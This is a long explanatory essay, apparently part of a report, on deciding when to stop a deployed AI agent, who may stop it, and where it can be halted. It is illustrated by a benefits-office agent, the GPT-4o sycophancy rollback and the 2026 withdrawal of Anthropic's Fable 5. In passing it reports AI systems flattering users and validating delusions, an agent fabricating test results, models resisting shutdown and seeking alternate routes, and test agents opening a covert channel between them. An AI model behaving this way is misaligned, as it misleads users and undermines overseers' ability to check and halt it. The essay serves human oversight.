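Some newer methods need fewer human-checked cases. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) describes software that combines a few human-checked cases with many automated judgements. It limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often staff check the results, if each batch contains enough human-checked cases. The method in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) needs no human-checked cases. But its guarantees depend on assumptions about how the data change, and its detection rates varied noticeably between runs, so an alarm from it is a better reason to audit more claims than to stop the agent.

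To test whether a new model version is worse than the old one, staff can run both on the same claims and check only those where the two disagree. Where they agree, both are right or both are wrong, so those claims cannot affect the difference between their error rates. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested this method on many pairs of models. In 2,406 trials where the update was no worse than the old version, the method never raised a false alarm. It could clear compressed versions of a model after people had checked a median of 24 cases.

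### Stopping before the evidence is complete

The office can stop a suspect agent before the test is finished. It should do so when the probability that the fault is real, multiplied by the harm expected before the question is settled, exceeds the harm that stopping it would cause.

Suppose each extra error costs 500 euros on average, in late rent, penalties and staff time. If the fault is real and causes 20 extra errors a day, four more days of operation cause 20 × 500 × 4 = 40,000 euros of harm. Stopping the system for those four days costs 12,000 euros, or 3,000 euros a day, mostly in overtime for caseworkers who sort the claims by hand. The office should therefore stop the system if it thinks the chance that the fault is real is more than 12,000 / 40,000, or 30%.

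The number of days cancels out because harm and cost both grow daily. An additional one-off cost of 10,000 euros to restart the agent would raise the threshold to 0.55. If the office could prevent the harm by holding only the letters, at 1,000 euros a day, the threshold would fall to 0.10. The calculation assumes that the caseworkers make no more errors than the agent normally does, so an office with tired staff should add the cost of their extra errors to the cost of stopping.

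The probability that an alarm is real depends on how common faults are, as well as on how accurate the test is. A 5% false-alarm rate therefore does not make an alarm 95% likely to be right. Suppose faults of this kind occur in 2% of four-day periods. Out of 1,000 periods, 20 have a fault, and the test detects 16 of them. It also gives a false alarm in 49 of the other 980. Only 16 of the 65 alarms are real, or about 25%, which is not quite enough for a stop. If the provider has just replaced the model, however, staff might put the chance of a fault at 20% before looking at any audits. The same alarm would then make a fault 80% likely, and the office should clearly stop.

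In that case the office may not have to wait for the alarm. Suppose staff find eight errors in the first 400 audited claims. That result is nearly five times as likely at an error rate of 2% as at 1%, so it raises the probability that the rate is 2% from a starting value of 20% to about 54%. The office should stop the agent on the second day. Starting probabilities are partly guesswork, and a manager who wants to keep the agent running can guess low, so it helps to write them down in advance, along with the limits.

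### Where the rule fails

The rule works well for many small errors that the office can put right, but much less well for irreversible harm. A family that loses its home because a letter went astray does not get it back when the office corrects the record, and that loss is hidden in an average of 500 euros per error when dozens of the other errors are trivial. Weather forecasters use the same comparison of costs and losses to decide when a warning is worth acting on. Stephenson (2025), in *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, considers a hazard that strikes on one day in 30 and does ten times as much damage as protection costs. Average losses are lowest when the forecaster raises false alarms on 8% of the safe days, but minimizing the risk of a very large total loss requires false alarms on 23% of them. An operator that fears a catastrophe more than steady, smaller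 losses should likewise stop on weaker evidence.

Stephenson assumes that the events are independent and notes that dependence generally makes total losses more variable. An agent's errors often share a cause, which is a reason for still more caution. Operators can also make harm easier to reverse. Perez proposes a legal delay between certain instructions and their final effect, so that a bank transfer waits before settlement and a deleted file stays recoverable. If the benefits office held its letters overnight, it could withdraw a bad batch in the morning.

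Violations of rights should not be weighed against the cost of a stop. If the law entitles claimants to have a person review every rejection, an office that prices each violation at 500 euros could keep violating that right whenever a stop would cost more. One confirmed violation should require a stop, as with any other intolerable act.

The rule can also go wrong when the people harmed have no say in the decision. Claimants lose most of the 10,000 euros a day, while the office pays the 3,000. If the office counts only the 50 euros it spends correcting each error, the faulty agent appears to cost 1,000 euros a day. The probability of a fault would then have to exceed 3 to justify a stop, which is impossible, so the office would never stop the agent. It has to count the claimants' losses in full. Even then, it is deciding for them how many euros to assign to the harm of a missed rent payment,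 and it would do better to set that figure with a tenants' or claimants' organisation.

### The GPT-4o rollback of April 2025

So far, the office has known what it is counting. OpenAI had a harder problem with an update to GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT, because its measurements looked good but did not cover the fault.

OpenAI began releasing the GPT‑4o update on April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that it supported delusions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement,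 *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about 24 hours. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the model had become "too sycophantic and annoying" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up*).

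Before the release, the model had generally done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in its A/B tests, in which a small number of users try the new version and the company compares their reactions. Some expert testers, however, had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's guidelines for its models discourage sycophancy, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. The company gave the test results more weight than the testers' concerns and released the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

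The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training, and the tests relied partly on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users was therefore likely to do well on those tests.

Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarises a *New York Times* investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's behaviour found it too sycophantic and warned against the release. It says management went ahead because users of the new version came back more often. It adds that the restored March version also had problems with sycophancy.

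Afterwards OpenAI said it would treat behaviour problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence was imperfect measurements or testers' judgement, and even if A/B tests looked good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users volunteer for an early trial phase, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

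The commitment to act on testers' judgement matters most, because a new test for sycophancy will not catch a different fault that nobody has anticipated. The stop-or-wait rule also supports this commitment. Delaying an update for a week does little harm while the old version still works, so even a modest probability of a serious fault justifies a delay. A benefits office could apply this by holding a new model version whenever two caseworkers independently report that its letters seem wrong, even if they cannot say why.

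### Who judges whether the system has failed?

In April 2025, OpenAI chose the measures, interpreted the testers' doubts and stood to gain from the release. Perez calls this a self-judging trigger, meaning that the organisation that would have to stop also decides whether the evidence requires a stop. The head of claims is in the same position on a smaller scale. After an alarm, they have to report a backlog of 2,000 claims a day to the director, and can easily find reasons to audit for one more week.

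The law rarely provides for anyone other than the operator to judge the risk. Perez surveyed forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found only two risk-based triggers that do not depend on the regulated organisation's own assessment, one in South Korea and one in Vietnam. The AI system can also corrupt the evidence the operator relies on, as Replit's agent reportedly did when it fabricated test results.

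Organisations sometimes stop themselves. In August 2026 OpenAI reported that it could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. It paused internal Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company assessed each task before letting it resume and kept a significant number on hold until it had moved them to more secure environments. The wording of the test probably helped, because a company that must act when it cannot rule out a danger has less room to wait than one that must first prove the danger. Still, OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the evaluations and decided what counted as secure.

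Reports from outsiders are the easiest remedy, and they can reveal faults that the operator never thought to measure. Users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days. Claimants are less able to spot a fault, because someone whose claim is in the wrong queue sees only that the money is late. Outside reports also arrive after the harm has begun, and an operator can ignore them unless someone has a duty to respond. Perez therefore proposes that when a deployer submits credible evidence, the supervising authority should have to evaluate the system and give a reasoned decision within a fixed period.

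Automatic limits work faster and leave nobody any discretion at the critical moment. People ignore even clear thresholds. Perez cites a finding that pilots abandon only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules require them to abandon every one. The benefits agent's credentials already expire every night, and the office could have the system renew them only when the day's audit results are in and below the limit. The agent would then stop unless there was evidence that it was working. Perez discusses a similar idea for computer chips that need periodic authorisation to keep running, and points out that it depends on who grants the renewal and on what evidence. An automatic limit also covers only what staff can count, so it would not have stopped the GPT-4o update.

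An independent auditor can weigh evidence that doesn't fit any formula, including the doubts of experienced testers. O'Brien and colleagues describe how this works in vaccine trials, where the investigator reports a participant's illness to the company, the regulator and an independent safety board, and either the company or the board can have the trial paused. The company can still stop the trial, but it can't decide alone that nothing is wrong. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has proposed something similar for AI laboratories, with outside evaluators who have the same access as employees and a right to publish. Anthropic and OpenAI have committed to the idea, but Perez notes that it would depend on contracts and goodwill, not on law.

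Audits are slow and expensive, and they can come far too late. In Michigan, the auditor general reviewed the fraud findings only after the state had demanded the money. The benefits office would do best to set automatic limits on the error rate and send copies of complaints to an auditor outside the claims department. The same auditor should draw the daily sample of 200 claims, which costs almost nothing and prevents the head of claims from choosing the easy ones.

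## Who should have the authority to stop the system?

On a Friday afternoon, the staff who audit the benefits agent find their sixteenth error in 1,000 claims, which is enough to trigger a stop. The head of claims is on a train and the director is in a meeting. The agent's next batch of letters will go out at five unless someone else in the building has the authority to halt it without asking them.

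Joseph Wallace, who runs AI and data governance at the software company Adobe, believes that nobody at most large companies has the authority to stop an AI system. In *The Real Question to Ask About AI Governance* (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, June 2026), he describes companies that have built model registers, monitoring dashboards and review councils. These help people see problems, but the ethics officers and councils who see them can usually only recommend a stop. The decision belongs to someone whose main job is to ship products and meet revenue targets. Wallace calls this kind of governance theatre and proposes asking who has the authority to stop a model, whether they know it is their job, and whether they can use that authority when it conflicts with somebody else's plans.

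Wallace argues from experience and doesn't count how many companies fail this test. "Theatre" is also a little harsh, since companies do sometimes stop a system under pressure, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. But that model's faults were widely reported. A benefits agent that misdirects letters gets far less attention, so someone needs to be responsible for stopping it.

### The system owner or an independent officer

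The obvious candidate is the system owner, in this case the head of claims. The head of claims knows the agent better than anyone else in the office and can tell whether a jump in errors comes from the agent or from a confusing new claim form. But the head of claims also has to answer for the backlog after a stop, and so has a reason to avoid one. Wallace (2026), in *Nobody Is Incentivized to Do AI Governance (Yet)*, sees the same conflict in large companies, which measure product managers on the features they ship.

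Adobe tries to correct for this. Every AI system has a named owner, and a central steering committee has what Wallace calls escalation authority. The committee reports to the trust and security organisation rather than the product team, so the people who can refuse do not work for the people who gain when a product ships.

The separate reporting line deals with the conflict of interest, but a committee is poorly suited to emergency shutdowns because it has to meet before it can act. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank’s AI?*, warn that accountability spread across a committee tends to stall when speed matters most. They work for Wolters Kluwer, which sells compliance products to banks, but their point is hard to dispute for a system that can repeat one fault across thousands of decisions. A committee is better suited to less urgent decisions, such as whether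 to restart the system. Wallace doesn't say how many systems Adobe has stopped, so outsiders can't judge how well the design works.

A single independent officer can stop the system at once, without worrying about the backlog. But an officer who doesn't have to deal with the backlog may order too many stops, and one who has never processed a claim may mistake an ordinary busy day for a failure. Frequent stops could also push staff towards unauthorised tools. MIT Sloan warns that too much governance has this effect, and MIT CISR describes a financial company, FinCo, where unchecked use of generative AI gave way to paralysis, after which staff went back to using AI without permission. Both were writing about the approval of new uses, but the same could happen with stops. If the benefits agent is off every other week, caseworkers may start pasting claims into a chatbot on their own phones, where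 nobody audits its use.

The benefits office can get most of the advantages of both by letting either the head of claims or the outside auditor stop the agent alone. The auditor already draws the daily sample and can learn what ordinary errors look like by reading some of those claims. If the two disagree, the agent stays off while the director decides. The more cautious of the two then prevails for a few hours, which does little harm.

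### The chief executive or the board

Only the chief executive or the board can approve a stop that means breaking a contract or closing a service for months, and only they can overrule every department at once. But they are also the furthest from the evidence, and most of what they know about the system comes from the people who run it. A board that meets six times a year can't hold an emergency power. Executives also feel commercial pressure directly, as they reportedly did before the GPT-4o release.

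The board is more useful when it decides beforehand who may stop each system and asks about every stop afterwards. It should also ask about alarms that did not lead to a stop, since nobody else has much reason to bring them up.

### Any employee who sees danger

In some industries any employee may halt work that looks unsafe, because the person who first sees a danger is often not the person in charge. This rule is known as stop-work authority, and Perez traces the idea to Victorian railways. London's Metropolitan Railway required everyone likely to be near an obstruction, from engine drivers to gatekeepers, to carry detonators, small charges that exploded under a passing wheel. A driver who heard one had to stop. In the benefits office, the person who first sees the danger is the caseworker who takes a call from a claimant who was sent somebody else's letter.

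Modern law often grants this authority more narrowly. US federal rules assign responsibility for emergency shutdowns at chemical plants to "qualified operators". Other workers have only the right to refuse work they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required refineries to let any employee recommend a shutdown and let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one.

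California had a good reason not to go further. An untrained worker who abruptly halts a chemical process may cause the explosion they were trying to prevent. Modern trains have a similar compromise. The passenger alarm applies the brakes if the train is at a platform, but between stations it only alerts the driver, who decides where passengers can get off safely. An operator can therefore give more people the right to stop a system when the danger is easy to see and the stop itself does little harm. Holding a batch of letters does very little harm, so every caseworker can have that right. Shutting down the whole agent in the middle of the day leaves claims half-processed, so that is better left to people who have practised it.

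An escalator should be the easiest case, because the danger is visible and anyone may press the stop button. Shortly before five in the morning on February 27, 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of a moving escalator at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, and his clothing caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. According to Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe*, about 12 people walked past before somebody called the emergency number, roughly 18 minutes after he fell. The stop button beside them was marked, but nobody pressed it for more than twenty minutes. An employee of the transit authority, the MBTA, stopped the escalator at 5:21, and McCluskey died ten days later.

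Indifference does not fully explain why riders did not press the button. Two of them pulled at McCluskey briefly before moving on, so they had seen that something was wrong. Perez also cites a study of security footage from several countries in which at least one bystander stepped in during nine out of ten public conflicts. The riders may not have noticed the button, or may have thought it was for staff. Those who saw others walk past may also have concluded that there was no emergency.

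Operators have sometimes encouraged this hesitation. Washington's transit authority at first avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared pranks, and ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator strangled a rider. London fines people who stop an escalator without an emergency. Employees also hesitate because a caseworker who halts the agent by mistake has to face a manager and colleagues who worked late to clear the resulting backlog. Training and a clear rule do not remove the problem, since some pilots continue with unstable landings despite having both.

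People do press the button, though. In June 2026 passers-by stopped an escalator that had trapped a person by their clothing, and rescuers freed the person unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026). After McCluskey's death the MBTA ran a campaign to remind riders of the buttons. In late July the same escalator at Davis caught another rider, and this time somebody stopped it within about two minutes. According to WHDH (2026), the person just ahead stopped it, and the victim had a hand injury. The campaign may have helped, and so may the news coverage of the death, but there are too few accidents to separate their effects.

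People who raise an alarm also need to know that somebody has received it. In 2013 a carriage filled with smoke at Holland Park station in London, and passengers pulled the alarm. It worked as designed, but nobody told them, and the doors stayed shut. About thirteen people, including children, climbed out onto the track. Investigators found that fear had spread because passengers "perceived little or no response". Similarly, a caseworker who holds a batch of letters and hears nothing for a day may not hold the next batch that looks wrong.

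### What wrongful stops cost

If everyone can stop a system, some stops will be unjustified. Greater Anglia, a British train company, counted 219 malicious uses of its alarms in 2018. These caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each.

The benefits office can estimate how much wrongful stops would cost. Suppose it has 40 caseworkers and each wrongly stops the agent once every two years, for a total of 20 wrongful stops a year. If each stop shuts the agent down for half a day, at 3,000 euros a day, the office loses 30,000 euros a year. If caseworkers can only hold the letters, at 1,000 euros a day, and somebody reviews each hold within two hours of an eight-hour day, the loss falls to 20 × 250 = 5,000 euros a year.

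A fault that doubles the error rate costs about 10,000 euros a day, and claimants bear most of it. A caseworker who catches such a fault three days before the audit would saves about 30,000 euros. At that rate, the right to shut down the whole agent pays for itself if caseworkers catch one fault a year, and the right to hold letters does so if they catch one every six years. The office doesn't know how often caseworkers would catch such faults, so the right to hold letters is the safer choice because it costs less.

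### Making the authority usable

The director should sign a document that names the people who may halt the system, lists what each may halt, and states that they need nobody's permission to do so. This document does not bind the provider. Duffus and May point out that a named owner inside a bank has no real authority over a rented system unless the contract grants it, which older software agreements usually do not. The benefits office can always cut the agent's access at its own end, but if the provider hosts the agent, the office also needs a contractual right to have the provider halt it.

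Somebody on the list has to be available whenever the agent is running. An agent that works around the clock runs 168 hours a week, and a full-time employee works about 40, so the office would need at least five people on the rota, and more to cover holidays. If it can't spare them, it can switch the agent off at night, since most claims can wait until morning.

Protecting people from reprisal is harder because reprisals are rarely open. The caseworker who stops the system may keep the job but lose the next promotion to a colleague who never caused trouble. A written promise not to penalize honest mistakes helps, but it helps more to take the overtime after a stop out of the director's budget instead of the team's. California and Connecticut forbid developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against safety staff who report a catastrophic danger, but these laws don't protect staff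 for halting a system.

Outsiders can also misuse an easy stop mechanism. Perez describes a case in which an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had changed a display name to match the owner's. Stop orders should therefore never go through the agent. Staff should log in to a separate control page, which checks who they are and what they may halt, and the agent should have no access to it. Where an agent controls physical equipment, Perez would add a manual control that anyone present can use without a password, since the only person near an overheating oven may be a child.

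The system should be harder to restart than to stop. In March 2019 the US aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX within days of its second crash, before anyone had established the cause. It lifted the ban 20 months later, after specifying the repairs every aircraft needed before flying again. The benefits office can apply the same principle by letting one person stop the agent but requiring two to restart it, one of them from outside the claims department. Otherwise a manager under pressure could switch it back on within the hour. The rule should not cover small stops, such as holding a batch of letters, because caseworkers will hesitate to make them if reversing them takes a formal review.

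For the benefits office, the delegation might look like this.

| Who | May do without asking | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Any caseworker | Hold all unsent letters | The head of claims or the auditor reviews the hold within two hours; either may release the letters, with a written reason |
| Head of claims, or the deputy on duty | Stop the agent completely | Tells the auditor and the director the same day |
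| Auditor, or the deputy on duty | Stop the agent completely | States in writing which trigger or concern led to the stop |
| Director | Stop the agent, or end its use for good | Explains the decision to staff and to the provider |
| Head of claims and auditor together | Restart the agent | The director decides if they disagree |

With this table in force, the letters on that Friday afternoon would not be sent. The auditor can stop the agent, and if the auditor has gone home, any caseworker can hold the batch.

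### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

People outside the office can also stop the agent. The provider is best placed to see faults that appear across many customers, and can halt a model everywhere at once. But it does not know which rent payments depend on the model, and it may have its own reasons to withdraw the model. A government can stop a system even when the provider and all its customers want to keep it running, as the US government did in June 2026.

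Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model on June 9. Claude Fable 5 was for the public, with safeguards that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive security work. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the release several times and had heard no objection.

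On Thursday, June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the administration that evening and the next morning. Officials were reportedly also worried about unauthorised Chinese access (Nolan, 2026).

The two sides disagree about how much notice Anthropic got. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. An administration official said that officials had already spent hours that morning trying to persuade the company. Digital Today, citing Politico, reports that officials first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily within 24 hours, and that it took about an hour and a quarter to get Dario Amodei on the phone. (The benefits agent would get through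 about 300 claims in that time, which is one more reason not to make a chief executive the only person who can order a stop.)

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. The order used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from both models, wherever they lived. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the partial stop the government had ordered became a complete one. Users had lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m.

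Anthropic complied but objected. The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, and the company understood that the technique was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, but only through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

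Officials, however, told Axios that Anthropic had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity and had not taken the problem seriously (*They screwed us*, 2026). A source familiar with the government's thinking said the government would never have issued its order to Anthropic if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

On June 26 the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, about 19 days after it went offline. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The company also promised government evaluators earlier access to new models and faster information about ways around their safeguards. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models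 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

### What the withdrawal meant for operators

Organisations that used Fable 5 had no say in this. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that developers' automated work stopped halfway through and that companies hurried to switch to rival models, including cheaper Chinese ones. Fable had been available for only three days, so few organisations can have depended on it heavily. The same order would have done far more damage after a year of use.

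Anthropic's other models stayed online throughout. An operator that had already tested one of them on its own tasks could have switched over that evening, perhaps with somewhat worse results. An operator without a tested substitute had to find one during the outage, and may have used it without the checks a new model needs.

Fable 5 also worked differently after it returned. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine programming, and when it blocks one, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. Subscribers got new usage limits, and organisations that reach Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft had to wait for those services to restore access. Operators should therefore treat a returning model as a new version and rerun their test cases before relying on it.

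The order also raised a problem of access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check the nationality of AI users. Such checks would be awkward for an employer with foreign staff, but with them in place, a similar order might cut off only some of the staff from the model.

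### Should governments hold this power?

The main argument for government power is that otherwise the company alone decides whether to stop its own system, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. If Fable's safeguards had really failed, criminals could have used the model within days to harm hospitals and banks that never chose to use it. Governments may also know things about foreign hackers that they cannot publish. Even critics of the June order accept that the government should have some power to stop a model. The blogger thezvi concludes in *The Once And Future Fable #3* that there was no real bypass, but still wants the White House to be able to take a model offline for a good reason, and to receive some deference in an emergency.

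The case against rests largely on how the administration used the power. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report, said the response "seems way out of line" with its contents. Anthropic's later tests support her view, because every model it tried, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one working attack in the report. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but it also says researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre found its safeguards, old and new, extraordinarily strong.

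Critics also fear that companies will learn to please officials rather than make safer models. Months earlier, the same administration had tried to punish Anthropic for its limits on military use, which makes it harder to believe that only technical facts mattered in June. One person described the outcome to Axios as a "de-facto licensing regime". OpenAI, which limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, objected that such a process keeps good tools from the people who defend computer systems.

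Government-imposed stops can also do lasting damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US Interior Department halted deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the order because the department had assumed every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The department then issued another order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. In a study that Perez cites, Amanda Hale estimates the loss at roughly 60,000 jobs.

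The first night of the June order is easier to defend than the weeks that followed. On June 12 officials had a report of a bypass and could not be sure how far it went. If it had unlocked the model's full hacking ability, it could have done far more harm than a weekend without Fable, so a short stop on weak evidence was reasonable. Each further day needed its own justification, but nobody had to give one publicly. Doing so might not have shortened the order, because Anthropic needed time to build and test the new classifier, but it would have let customers know what they were waiting for.

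Perez proposes rules for such orders. Each should state its reasons, name the activity to be stopped and limit the disruption to other users. It should expire after a short period unless the authority shows again that it is necessary, and it should set out the conditions for a restart and who may certify that they have been met. Affected companies should get a prompt review. The US Clean Air Act provides a precedent by letting the environmental regulator issue emergency orders that last up to sixty days. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would allow a review but sets no time limit.

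An automatic expiry is the opposite of the rule for the benefits office, where a stopped agent stays off until two people agree to restart it. The rules differ because the office pays overtime for every day its agent is off, so it has a strong reason to restart and needs a rule that holds it back. A government that halts a model bears little of the cost to the companies and agencies that relied on it, so it needs a deadline that makes it review the evidence again.

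## What does it take to stop a running AI system?

When the auditor orders the benefits agent to stop, the agent may have a claim open, 180 letters waiting in the mail queue and a request on its way to the provider's model. Its program may run on one company's computers and the model on another's. Stopping the system at any one of these points can leave the rest running, so the office has to work out beforehand where to stop it and in what order.

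### From the escalator to the agent

Perez describes four kinds of stop, using an escalator, a chemical plant, a railway and an AI agent as examples. The escalator is the simplest because one button stops the whole machine, and stopping it is usually safe. Even so, it can stop in two ways. A "glide stop", used for ordinary halts, brings the steps gently to rest within about a metre and a half. An emergency stop takes effect at once and can injure riders.

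Stopping a chemical plant abruptly is dangerous because it holds material that is hot, under pressure or in the middle of a reaction, so engineers work out the order of shutdown steps in advance. Sensors and automatic valves carry out the shutdown when a reading crosses a threshold, and in many plants a loss of power also triggers it. The shutdown equipment itself needs protection. In 2017, investigators found malware designed to reprogram the safety controllers at a Saudi petrochemical plant. They discovered it only because it had accidentally shut the plant down.

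A stopped train endangers the train behind it, so the Metropolitan Railway's 1898 rules sent the guard of a stalled train back along the line for at least three-quarters of a mile, laying detonators to warn the next driver. Stopping the benefits agent could also affect people who never use it. Suppose the emergency housing team works through the claims that the agent has suggested as urgent. When the agent stops, the team gets no new suggestions and thinks it is a quiet day. Unless somebody tells the team that the agent has stopped, families who need a room tonight will wait until it is running again.

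An AI agent can combine all these difficulties. It may be halfway through a task, other systems may depend on it, and several firms may each control a part of it. Some models have also resisted shutdown in tests, so operators should be able to stop a system without its cooperation.

### Six places to halt an agent

A model can only produce output, such as a request to send a letter. A separate, ordinary program carries out the request through the agent's accounts. If staff close those accounts, the program can't send the letter, whatever the model writes. Perez identifies six places where someone could halt an agent.

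| Place | Who usually controls it | What a halt achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's output | The provider | The model issues no new instructions | Instructions it has already issued |
| Tool connections | The operator | The agent loses that tool, such as the mail system | The program, which may try again or use another tool |
| The server running the agent program | The operator or a cloud company | That copy of the program ends | The model, and any copy of the program that starts elsewhere |
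| The servers running the model | The provider | The model stops answering requests | The program, with any tool requests already under way |
| The processors | The chip maker or a regulator | Without access to processors, nobody can run the model | Chips that people already have, since export controls cover buying them and not running them |
| The power supply | The utility or the data centre | The local equipment goes dead | Everything the agent has set in motion elsewhere; the logs may be damaged |

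The benefits office controls the tool connections and, if it hosts the program itself, the program's server. It should cut the tool connections first, because the agent can affect claimants only through the mail tool and the claims system. But an agent may look for another route, as Claude did in the cases Anthropic disclosed in October. The benefits agent has few other routes, since it has only those two tools and no internet access. These limits make the agent easier to stop as well as safer to run.

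Shutting down the program's server is more thorough, but many cloud services automatically restart a stopped program, so staff have to switch off that feature first. They should also look for other copies of the program, such as one that a technician started for a test and forgot.

To halt the model, the office needs the provider's help. The provider can block one customer's requests without affecting anyone else, or shut down the model's servers, which cuts off everyone who uses them. An ordinary operator can do little through the processors or the power supply, because controls that would halt a model from inside the processor are still proposals, and cutting the power in a shared data centre would also take down other organisations' systems.

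Perez acknowledges that the list is not complete. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company had meant to keep apart during a test found a way to exchange messages through a shared store of software components. Closing that channel would have been a seventh way to intervene. An operator that runs several agents should therefore know how they exchange information and be able to cut the connection.

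When several firms each control a part, they also have to act together, and goodwill may not be enough. Perez gives the example of Conficker, a computer worm that began to spread in November 2008. Containing it required antivirus companies, domain registries and internet service providers to work together in a voluntary coalition. One participant said the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". Perez proposes that everyone whose help would be needed to stop a system agree to a binding plan before deployment. For the benefits office, a one-page attachment to each contract might be enough. It would list an emergency phone number and state what the firm must halt, how quickly, and how it will confirm that it has.

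### What survives every stop

Halting an agent at any of the six places affects only what it does next. A mail server delivers emails it has already accepted, and a bank processes payment orders it has already received, whether or not the agent is still running. Records the agent has changed stay changed. Perez calls these effects the "blind spot" of stopping. Some of them happen after the halt. If the agent scheduled an email on Friday for Monday morning, it will still go out unless somebody removes it from the queue.

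Staff have to correct completed actions separately, which takes far longer than stopping the agent. Suppose they stop it after the five days of audits that reveal a doubled error rate. By then, the agent has handled 10,000 claims. About 200 contain errors, but nobody knows which ones. At three minutes per claim, caseworkers would need 500 hours to recheck all 10,000.

Restoring the claims database from a backup would be quicker, but it would erase about 9,800 correct decisions and everything the caseworkers did that week. It is better for the log to record each field's old value next to the new one, so that staff can reverse a single change without touching the rest.

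### When is a stopped system safe?

A system is in a safe state when it does no further harm and leaves no dangerous task half done. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to halt in a safe state, but Perez points out that it does not define the term. He describes a disaster that shows why a definition matters.

On the evening of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer applied too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive to maintain their pressure. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as the railway's instructions directed. The air pressure leaked away, and the train rolled downhill and derailed in the centre of town. The fire and explosions killed 47 people.

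The firefighters had switched off something that was holding a danger back. An office could do the same. Suppose the claims system automatically closes a claim if missing documents don't arrive within 30 days of the agent's note that they are missing. If staff stop the agent and hold its letters, the claimants never learn that anything is missing, but the deadlines keep running. Their claims close a month later, when everyone in the office thinks the problem is over. To reach a safe state, staff also have to pause the deadlines.

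An abrupt stop can also interrupt a task between two steps. The benefits agent puts a claim in a queue, writes a note for the caseworker and then orders a letter. If staff cut its access after the first step, the claim looks sorted, but the caseworker gets no note and the claimant gets no letter. Staff can avoid this by letting the agent finish its open claims, but then an agent they no longer trust makes a few more decisions.

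How staff should stop the agent depends on the reason for the stop. If the error rate has risen, the agent can finish its open claims while the mail system holds the letters. If the agent has sent one claimant's records to another, staff should cut its access at once and repair the half-finished claims by hand. Machinery standards similarly distinguish between cutting the power immediately and winding the machine down first.

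### A stop sequence for the benefits agent

The full sequence for an immediate stop could run as follows:

1. **Freeze outgoing letters.** They come first because they reach people outside the office and nobody can recall them. Staff set the freeze in the mail system, where the agent can't lift it, and include letters scheduled for later.
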